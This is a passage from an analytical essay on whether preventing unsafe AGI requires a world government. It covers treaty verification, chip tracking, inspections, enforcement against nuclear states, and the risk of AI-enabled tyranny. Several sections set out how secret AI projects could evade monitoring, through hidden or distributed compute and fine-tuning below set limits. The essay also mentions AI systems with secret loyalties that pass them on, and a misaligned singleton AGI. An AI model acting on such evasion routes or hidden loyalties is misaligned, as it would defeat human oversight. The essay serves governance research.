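But a body that governed only AGI would still need great power behind it. To stop the United States or China from building AGI, it would need either overwhelming force of its own or the steady support of states that have such force. If it had its own force, it would effectively be a world government, because an organisation that could coerce both superpowers over AI could coerce anyone over anything. If it relied on those states, it would work only as long as the superpowers agreed, so it would be closer to a treaty with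 effective inspections.

War would make it harder for an international body with narrow powers to enforce a ban on AGI. In a speech of December 1947, reported by The Spectator (1947), Russell accepted that international inspection might prevent countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime, but he did not think it could do so once a war had begun. He concluded that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons would be enough. Similarly, two countries that had honestly stopped their AGI research might both restart it in the first week of a war over Taiwan. To guarantee that there would be no AGI, an authority would therefore also have to prevent wars between great powers, which is a much bigger job than regulating data centres.

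#### A dominant state

Bostrom concedes that, under his hypothesis, one superpower would in theory be enough if it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. Like Russell's American plan, this arrangement needs no agreement among equals, so it avoids the difficulty that undermines a voluntary federation.

Russell's plan depended on a monopoly that lasted only until 1949, and nobody has a comparable one now. If the United States threatened China with war, it would be threatening a country that can destroy American cities. A state could perhaps become dominant by building superintelligence first, but it would have to take the most dangerous step before it became dominant, and the race would have made that step more dangerous. Its dominance could protect the world only from unsafe AGIs built after its own.

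#### An AI that rules

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine could be a singleton without being intrusive. It might only guarantee security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. It need not be rigid or unimaginative like a large bureaucracy.

Having a superintelligence govern the world to prevent unsafe AGI has the same problem as relying on a dominant state, but in a worse form. Someone would have to build the superintelligence, align it correctly and give it power over everyone, and a mistake would produce the disaster that the plan was meant to avoid. The plan might be reasonable to want once people have solved alignment, but it cannot keep the world safe until then.

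Taken literally, the argument supports an authority that has a narrow remit and enormous power and is established early. It does not require a world parliament or common laws on other subjects. It also does not support racing for dominance, since the authority is supposed to prevent that race.

Even the right kind of authority could misjudge the risks of a technology. Bostrom describes technologies whose risks are hidden, so that even well-coordinated and well-meaning people would decide to use them. If the main problem with AGI is that nobody can tell whether a system is aligned, a world government would be as likely as anyone to misjudge a particular test. But it could wait ten years for a better test without worrying that a rival would build AGI first.

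### Is the world like a country without police?

Tomasik argues for a world government by comparing the world with a country. The US government has a monopoly on military development, so Texas and California have no arms race. If the world had one government, countries would not need an arms race either. Scholars of international relations call this the domestic analogy.

The facts behind the argument are good. The criminologist Manuel Eisner has estimated that homicide in western Europe fell from 20 or more killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in modern times. The growth of states was probably part of the reason, as people who once carried knives for protection came to rely on courts. Literacy, trade and changing manners may also have helped.

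But governments have not ended large-scale violence inside their borders. The American Civil War killed at least 600,000 people, and the Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million. Einstein would not have let members of his world government secede, so he accepted that it might face a civil war. Such a war could be as destructive as one between great powers, and each side would have the same reason to build AGI that rival states have now.

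States also differ from people in ways that make anarchy among them easier to live with. There are fewer than 200 of them, and only a handful matter for AGI, so they can watch each other and build up reputations over decades. The political theorist Hedley Bull added in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states are much harder to kill. In Hobbes's state of nature, even the weakest person can kill the strongest, for example while he sleeps, so nobody can ever feel secure. A large country can keep watch at all times, and it can usually survive a surprise attack long enough to respond.

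AGI could remove that difference. If a lead of a few months let one state disarm another, large countries would be as vulnerable to each other as Hobbes's individuals, and his argument would fully apply to them. If James Fearon is right that a nuclear deterrent would survive even a large lead in AI, large countries would stay much safer than individuals, and the analogy would stay weak. So the case for a world government, like the case for racing, depends largely on how decisive a lead in AI would be, which is disputed. The danger of misaligned AI is a separate argument for a world government, because it does not depend on what one state could do to another.

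The analogy also shows that a monopoly of force is not enough. The American government has the police and soldiers to stop its AI companies from racing, but it settled for a voluntary accord. A world government whose leaders admired or depended on AI companies might do the same.

Finally, most countries grew by conquest, and few began with a contract like the one Hobbes imagined. The thirteen American states did unite by agreement, but they shared a language and had just fought a war on the same side. If the history of states is a guide, a world government is more likely to form through a dominant power than through federation.

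### Is a world state coming anyway?

Some writers think the world will unify whether or not anyone argues for it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that two forces push the world toward a single state. The first is increasingly destructive weapons, which make independent states less able to protect their people. The second is the struggle of individuals and groups to be recognised as equals, which they cannot securely achieve while a stronger neighbour may ignore them. In his account, the world passes from a bare system of states through a society of states, a world society and a system of collective security to a world state, and every stage before the last is unstable.

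Bostrom sees a similar long trend, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nations to today's international organisations. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects a democratic global state that he calls "Globa". Danaylov (2012) reports in *Hugo de Garis on AI* that de Garis thinks ever faster internet connections will spread a common language and culture and encourage countries to form larger blocs.

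The record since 1945 does not fit these predictions well. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and has 193 now, because empires broke up into independent countries. The United States and China have become more hostile to each other while the internet has spread to most of the world. None of this refutes Wendt, since a long trend can survive an 80-year interruption. But even if he is right that a world state will eventually form, a process that takes generations would not protect us from an AGI that may arrive within years.

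### Eighty years without one

The supporters of world government in 1945 also made testable predictions. In an article quoted in Time's *Einstein on Politics*, Einstein wrote that year that war was inevitable as long as there were powerful sovereign nations. Russell expected either a world authority or a war that would wipe out all large cities. Neither happened. States kept their sovereignty and their nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki.

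The best historical reply to this argument is that Russell and Einstein, who were intelligent and well informed, made the same claim about the same kind of states and underestimated how far fear of retaliation would restrain them. People who now say that only a world government can save humanity from AGI may be making the same mistake.

The strength of this reply depends on how lucky the world has been. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years, since the Soviet test of 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 93%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 5% only 2%. So the record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it barely distinguishes between 0.1% and 1%. Over the next 70 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% would mean about a 7% chance of nuclear war, while a yearly risk of 1% would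 mean about a 50% chance.

Other evidence suggests the risk was not tiny. Bostrom notes that archives opened since the Cold War have revealed a series of incidents that seem to have brought the world close to disaster, though scholars dispute how close. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the long peace has made governments complacent, so they behave as if deterrence will work forever.

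Even if luck played no part in the record of nuclear deterrence, that record would not carry over well to AGI. Deterrence works by influencing the decision to use a weapon. A nuclear missile does nothing until someone launches it, and the person who would give the order knows to expect retaliation. With misaligned AGI, the dangerous act is building and running it. The builders may believe it is safe, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter people from an accident they do not expect.

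The better comparison is therefore with how well the world has prevented states from building nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, partly because of treaties and pressure from the great powers. This is an impressive result by the usual standards of diplomacy, and states achieved it without a world government. But several of the nine built their weapons in secret and against the wishes of the most powerful states. The world could tolerate nine nuclear powers because no accident with their weapons killed everyone. It might not survive nine separate attempts at AGI, so any authority would have to be much better at finding and stopping secret projects than the great powers have been.

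## What it would take to stop a rogue programme

A rogue programme is a state's AGI project that breaks an international agreement or operates outside one. To stop it, an enforcer, such as a world government or a group of states, would have to know where the chips are, detect large training runs and banned research, confirm a breach, and act before the project succeeded.

Shulman and Armstrong expected this to be harder than policing nuclear weapons. A bomb needs rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, but they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Monitoring those would have to be extremely intrusive and cover every country in the agreement. They were writing in 2011, before it was clear that leading models would need many thousands of specialised chips. Most verification plans now involve tracking those chips, much as nuclear inspectors track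 uranium.

### A draft agreement

One detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains the full text of a possible treaty, with commentary. The treaty is meant to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto.

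The limits on training count the arithmetic operations that a training run uses.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Over 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | Over 10²² operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips together | Over 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

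These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists usually spend.

Scher and colleagues believed the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they saw no political will to do so.

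### Knowing where the chips are

Controlling new chips is the easiest part. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

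The companies' home governments already have the legal power to require this kind of tracking. The main gap is China, which has its own growing chip industry. An enforcer that did not include China could not track the chips made there.

Chips that people already own are harder to find. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China in general and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Working from this count, Koopmanschap and Barten think that more searching would account for most of the 4.5 million but leave about a million. That would be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each, if one government controlled them all.

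Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 100,000 to a million H100s had probably reached China illegally. Their draft gives each country 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. To check the register, an enforcer would need sales records, information from the black market and the right to search buildings.

### Detecting large training runs

At a declared data centre, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on every cable that would record a mathematical fingerprint of all data entering or leaving. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched the fingerprint, so a developer would have trouble smuggling out the results of a secret run. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing,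 the draft would require the operator to switch them off.

Whether an undeclared data centre can be detected depends mainly on its size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below.

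| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A power supply fit for a small city |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling like that of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 117 days | A 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the main limit in under two weeks. That would not give its owner AGI, since the draft sets the limit well below the level its drafters considered dangerous. A run 100 times the limit would take the same chips more than three years.

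A state could try to hide a bigger cluster on the seabed, in a mine or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Putting it on the seabed is technically possible, but large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are very difficult underwater. Repairs would be easier in a mine, and easier still in the industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Such a site would draw about 130 megawatts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might not need the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 chips but cannot rule it out.

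A developer could also spread one training run over many small sites, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that recent advances may make this practical for leading models. Searching for large buildings would then be less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests relying more on whistleblowers and on records of who has held each chip, which can work however small the sites are.

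The draft's weakest limit is probably the one on further training. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to register, could reach 10²³ operations in about 73 days. A rogue programme could download one of today's strong open-weight models and train it further. Zhipu improved GLM-5.3 through further training, though it probably used far more chips.

Any state can use satellites to look for data centres in another state. Flying drones over them requires access to the country's airspace, and checking for suspicious electricity use requires help from its power companies, both of which a rogue state would refuse.

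### Detecting banned research

A limit on compute gets weaker as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself. Their draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medicine could continue.

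The people who do this research are easier to monitor than their ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that several tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences. Officials could interview the most important researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in their organisations.

But early experiments need very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the draft's registration limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. On this point, Shulman and Armstrong's pessimism still looks right.

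Researchers need more chips to find out whether an idea works at scale, because many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones. A state that did its early research in secret might use a large, declared data centre for the next stage. Inspectors there could compare the training code with a list of approved methods and investigate anything new. This check would fail if the state also had a large secret data centre.

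Scher lists 28 ways to detect banned research and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. An enforcer could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. America's financial regulator, the SEC, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This is plausible for companies and universities, but penalties would do little to deter researchers whose own government had ordered the work, because those researchers would have more to fear from refusing.

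There will also be fewer potential whistleblowers if AI systems take over the research, because a secret programme would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any scientists. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That view is harder to defend now that METR thinks AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. An agreement that began today would have to monitor what existing models are used for as well as the training of new ones.

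### Confirming a breach

A satellite image of a strange building can't prove what the building is used for, so somebody has to go inside. The draft allows challenge inspections, which are searches of suspected sites at short notice. The host country would have 24 hours to open the site, during which officials could watch it and search departing vehicles. A day is long enough to erase a lot of data but probably not to remove 10,000 chips unseen.

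The treaty's weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto a search of their own territory. Both would still run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the treaty's inspectors learned. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

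Governments also disagree about how much inspection is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests required on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

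AI inspections might increase distrust, because the same data centre may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and an army. An inspector who learned enough to rule out a banned training run might also learn how quickly the inspected country could put its chips to military use. Daley expects a vicious circle in which that country restricts what inspectors can see, its rival becomes more suspicious, and the rival demands even more access.

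### The nuclear record

The best evidence that inspections can work comes from nuclear arms agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds: those that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. There were few known attempts at serious cheating, and the systems detected all of them.

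This is encouraging, but it rests on only a handful of attempts, and nobody can count cheating that was never discovered. The earlier, weaker inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections, and its case persuaded governments to give the agency more power to look for undeclared sites. Every country whose secret facilities the older inspections missed was exposed or abandoned its programme before it could build a bomb.

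Baker concludes that checking on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, if governments prepared for it. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They would also need a modest first system that they could expand quickly, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

That is a fair answer to Shulman and Armstrong for very large training runs. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium or uranium for a bomb, while the number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Inspectors also had the chance to learn from their failure in Iraq, and a first failure with AGI might not allow that.

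North Korea is a different kind of failure, because other countries knew for over a decade before it tested a bomb that something was wrong, but had no way to stop it with consequences they would accept. In 1992 inspectors found evidence that it had made more plutonium than it had admitted, and the next year it refused to let them examine two suspected sites. The United States considered bombing its main reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which have not made it give up its weapons.

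Scher and colleagues tried to stop countries from evading their agreement by withdrawing from it. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. If it then worked on superintelligence, the other members could still use force against it. A government determined to build AGI would probably ignore the notice period, so the rule depends on what the other members would be prepared to do.

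### Acting in time

An enforcer's chance of catching a secret project depends heavily on how long the project takes. Suppose the enforcer has a 5% chance of discovering the project each month. The chance that the project stays hidden for n months is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of finding it by then is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Suppose also that the enforcer needs four months after discovery to confirm the breach, agree on a response and carry it out.

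| Length of project | Chance of finding it before it ends | Chance of finding it in time to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 71% | 64% |
| 12 months | 46% | 34% |
| 6 months | 26% | 10% |

To find a six-month project as often as a 24-month one, the enforcer would need a monthly chance of detection of about 19%, almost four times the chance needed for the longer project. Even then, the discovery could come at any point before the project ended. As Daley points out, discovering a banned training run after someone has finished and copied the model gives governments information but no warning.

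More efficient algorithms shorten the project. Suppose a state with a fixed number of hidden chips would need 24 months to train an AGI. If the compute required falls threefold a year, a project that began a year later would take eight months, and one that began two years later would take under three. The chance of finding it would drop from 71% to 34% and then to 13%. Alternatively, the state could still take 24 months but use fewer chips. A project that needed 10,000 chips at first would need only about 1,100 after two years, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. A successful ban on research would slow the decline in required compute. The rest of the agreement therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

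An intelligence explosion would shorten the time much more. In the earlier example, where development times start at six months and keep halving, the third successor and all later ones would arrive in the last three months of the year. An enforcer that discovered the project after nine months would have at most three months to act, and would already face a system two generations ahead of the one the project began with.

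Governments can impose sanctions on a country years after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but Shulman and Armstrong feared that a secret intelligence explosion would make the violator of an AI agreement strong enough to withstand them. They also suggested that whoever had the first strong AI might use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else, if it worked as intended.

Governments could try to gain time by slowing AI training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses technical restrictions on data centres, such as tight limits on the data that can secretly leave them, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around them, unless AI was greatly speeding up their research. Governments could use that year to build more secure chips. But the restrictions would slow only the data centres that governments knew about.

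Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would gain far more time. Scher and colleagues think a rogue state might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose not to propose this because people would lose the use of today's AI, and because they were optimistic that strong monitoring would be enough. The case for their choice weakens as the compute needed for AGI falls.

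### When the violator has nuclear weapons

The draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would first try trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

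Destroying a data centre is fairly easy once someone has found it. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a claim that one kind of attack, costing as little as $20,000, could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

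The next step is the greater problem. As precedents for using force, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All three targeted countries that had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Suppose an enforcer is 60% sure that a nuclear-armed state has a secret AGI project, and thinks such a project would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A successful strike would remove a 12% risk. If the strike itself had a 15% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the two disasters were equally bad, the enforcer would do better to hold back. If inspectors could raise its confidence to 90%, the strike would remove an 18% risk and would be the better choice. Uncertainty therefore helps protect a nuclear-armed violator, which gives it a strong reason to keep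 inspectors out.

A nuclear-armed state would know that others were reluctant to attack it, so their threats would be less likely to deter it. A small nuclear power such as North Korea would have trouble getting enough chips, so an embargo might stop it without an attack. An embargo would be less likely to stop the United States or China, which already have the chips and researchers as well as nuclear weapons.

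The draft offers little protection against either of them. The Executive Council could not even find that one of them had broken the agreement unless the accused agreed. Any member may take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, but in practice only the United States could take serious action against China, and only China against the United States. (Some strategists hope that the fear of mutual sabotage would keep both from racing.)

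Scher and colleagues mention some ways to apply pressure without bombs. American and Chinese officials could install switches that would permanently shut down each other's data centres. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. The two countries could also put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the agreement broke down. These ideas are promising for declared chips, but a secret cluster would have no switch. A government might also fear that its rival would use the switches in a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan.

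### What needs a world government

Many of these steps do not require a world government. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and a few others controls most of the supply of advanced chips. This is how it would compare with a world government that had its own inspectors, courts and armed forces:

| Step | Coalition without China | World government |
|---|---|---|
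| Tracking new chips | Possible, except for those made in China | Possible everywhere |
| Finding existing chips | Sales records, spies and satellites | Also searches and electricity records |
| Detecting training runs | Good at members' sites, only large sites elsewhere | Good at declared sites, but small hidden ones could still escape |
| Detecting banned research | Mostly spies and defectors outside its own territory | Interviews and auditors everywhere |
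| Confirming a breach | Needs the suspect's consent | A court order |
| Stopping the project | Embargo, or force against a weak state | Police, if no province has nuclear weapons |

If China joined the coalition and cooperated honestly, the coalition could do the first four almost as well as a world government. A world government would have the biggest advantage in the last two, because it could search a superpower's territory and arrest the people responsible without the superpower's permission, while a coalition could do so only as long as the superpower consented.

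A world government would still have to check that its provinces were obeying, by counting their chips, inspecting their data centres and keeping track of their researchers. Turning a country into a province would not make a container of 100 chips any easier to see from space. Provincial officials might want an AGI of their own and warn a secret project of a coming search, so the central government could not leave inspections to the local police.

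A world government would also have to take away the provinces' nuclear weapons before its police could be sure of getting into every province. That would require another difficult search, since a province that hid a dozen warheads could resist the central government much as North Korea has resisted the United Nations. Until every province had disarmed, the world government would face the same choice states would face today, between tolerating an illegal project and risking nuclear war.

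A world government would also lose defectors as a source of information. Today a scientist on a secret project can flee to a rival country, which has every reason to listen. Under a world government, a scientist could still report a provincial project to the central authorities, but if those authorities were running the project, there would be no foreign country to flee to.

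## The dangers of a world government

A government strong enough to stop any state from building unsafe AGI would also be strong enough to oppress everyone on Earth, with nobody outside it to help them. Immanuel Kant raised this fear in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, even with the wars between them, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought laws lost their force as a government's territory grew, so a government of the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He wanted a voluntary league of free states instead.

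The more reassuring part of Kant's prediction is that the despotism would collapse, but technology has made this less likely. In his time, an order from Madrid took months to reach Manila. A government with satellites, and with AI to read the reports from every district, might be able to keep control of the whole world.

### Permanent tyranny

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century didn't last. These governments tried to control almost every part of life and killed over 100 million civilians. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was most secure while millions of their people were starving. Their systems softened because later leaders, such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping, were unwilling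 to rule as Stalin and Mao had.

Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then its economy and weapons fall behind and a rival may eventually overthrow it. Officials of a totalitarian world government would have no better country to compare theirs with, and the government could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

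*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical ways totalitarian states have ended. A world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it, and advanced AI might protect it from resistance and failed succession.

Resistance works because rulers need other people's cooperation. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike across Germany, and he gave up within a week. A loyal AI workforce would remove the need for this cooperation, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. They add that AI systems with secret loyalties might pass them on to the systems they helped to build. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone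 else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. A world government that ran the only legal AGI project would have exclusive access from the start.

AI could also solve the problem of succession for a totalitarian regime. Caplan wrote that the real threat to such a regime was the secret sceptic inside the ruling party, who might one day inherit power. He worried that brain scans might expose such people, or that life extension might keep a dictator in office forever. A ruler with obedient AGI might need neither, because he could order it to enforce his policies after his death. It might never reverse them as Khrushchev reversed some of Stalin's.

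People living under an oppressive world government could not leave it, as Ilya Somin points out in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. Today governments have some reason to treat people well because workers and investors can go elsewhere. Somin favours globalisation, so his objection does not rest on national pride.

#### Would rival states be any safer?

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, James Hughes (2008) replied to such warnings that anarchy also has risks. If rival states race to AGI, the winner might impose its rule on everyone, without a constitution or anyone else's consent. Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might therefore protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does.

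Caplan disagreed. He expected any world government to begin democratically, but thought there was at least a modest chance that it would decay, and by then no free countries would be left to act as a safety valve. He doubted that one country could conquer the world through a breakthrough in AI, because modern communications would let others copy it too soon. China has stayed only about half a year behind the United States, which supports him so far, but a lead of that length could be decisive in a very fast intelligence explosion.

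The danger also depends on what the authority does with AGI. If it banned AGI and had none itself, its leaders would still need human soldiers and officials. They might secretly break the ban, but the ban would at least make an AGI project evidence of wrongdoing. If the authority's job was to build AGI, its leaders could assemble everything they needed for a coup while appearing to do that job.

### A single point of failure

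If the world's one authorised AGI turned out to be misaligned, there would be no other AGI to detect or contain it. Suppose that each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AGI. Five projects would then have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Five projects would be safer than one only if the other AIs could contain a misaligned one nearly four times out of five. That success rate seems optimistic if attack is easier than defence, or if the projects use similar methods and their AIs share the same flaw.

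*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that even a superintelligence without rivals might not take everything from people. The argument resembles the economist Mancur Olson's observation that a roving bandit steals all he can, while one who settles in a village leaves people enough to keep working so he can rob them again. Similarly, an AI that depended on human output would have an "encompassing interest" in keeping people productive. If there were several superintelligences, people might flee from a greedy one to a rival, which would further limit how much each took.

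This argument is weak because a superintelligence might have no more use for human output than farmers with tractors had for horses. Even if the argument held, a prudent autocrat would rule us, which is not a good reason to accept a lone misaligned AI.

A better defence of a single project is that, without rivals, it could have time to run several separately designed systems that check each other and to give outside scientists access. But these checks would help only if the project's leaders wanted to hear bad news. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report problems, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If a world government became repressive, its engineers might keep quiet about the first signs of misalignment, so tyranny would make an AI accident more likely.

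### One policy for everyone

A bad policy usually harms only the country that adopts it. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people in China, but the famine did not spread to India or Japan. A world government could make such a mistake everywhere at once. It would also be slower to notice, because governments often learn that a policy is bad by seeing a neighbour do better without it. If a worldwide rule on AI blocked a valuable medical treatment, for example, there might be no country where patients had received it and others could see the benefit.

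Voters would have trouble correcting such mistakes. Many know little about what their national government does, and the Cato Institute argues that a world government would make this worse.

The usual case for letting countries experiment assumes that failures are local and that people survive to learn from them. Neither may be true of unsafe AGI. It makes sense to have one global rule about building something that could kill everyone, while letting countries set their own rules for schools, hospitals and ordinary software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) favours plural control of AI and argues that the United States cannot beat China at centralisation, but it accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger AI that can materially help to make a pathogen.

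### Getting there

Creating a world government could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project could provoke a preemptive attack, and a world authority that planned to disarm every state could provoke one for the same reason. Countries outside Einstein's partial world government would see it as the largest hostile alliance in history.

Disarming would be dangerous even among governments that had agreed to it. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that stability required weapons that could survive a first strike. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists also think stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. As countries handed over their weapons, they would lose this source of stability. The temptation to cheat would grow as disarmament neared its end, because fifty hidden warheads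 matter little against a rival with thousands but could be decisive against a rival with none.

Setting a date for a worldwide ban on AGI might also speed up the race, since a country that built AGI before the deadline could demand special treatment. The United States carried out 37 nuclear tests in the seven weeks before a moratorium on testing began on 31 October 1958.

Governments could reduce these risks by starting with steps that leave no country vulnerable, such as registering chips and exchanging inspectors, and disarming last. They could also announce a ban and freeze large training runs on the same day. Above all, the United States and China would both have to join from the beginning. A world government founded by consent would be much less likely to start a war than one founded by force, but consent is also the hardest thing to get.

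#### Who would join?

No great power has offered to give up its armed forces. The UN Charter of 1945 provided for special agreements under which members would make troops available to the Security Council, but no country has ever signed one. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only once international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first.

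The nuclear powers are still reluctant to disarm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nobody can force them to, and that their leaders believe disarming unilaterally would destroy them politically. They also fear that a rival wants to remove their governments, perhaps using new technology, and AGI would make this fear worse.

Some scholars find a world government more plausible. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reported that the idea was returning to mainstream scholarship on international relations. Caplan, who dreads a world government, thinks one could emerge over several centuries as regional unions grow and merge. His main example is the European Union, which he judged in 2008 to be perhaps halfway to a regional government. Britain has since left, and the remaining members still command their own armies.

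A frightening accident could change minds much faster. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who said an invasion from space would make world government a respectable idea overnight. But after the Hugging Face attack, the American government went no further than a voluntary accord.

### Designs that might limit the danger

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for a kind of union that would protect people from each other without giving them a master. He sees a threat in both anarchy, where nobody stops people from attacking each other, and hierarchy, where the ruler who stops them can attack them himself. His alternative, which he calls "negarchy", is an order in which the members restrain each other.

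His model is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The union had its own courts and a small army, but the states kept militias, many citizens had guns, and Congress, the president and the judges could block each other. For the nuclear age, he wants strong arms control institutions that would make it harder for any government to use its weapons quickly or alone, without putting all the weapons in the hands of a central ruler.

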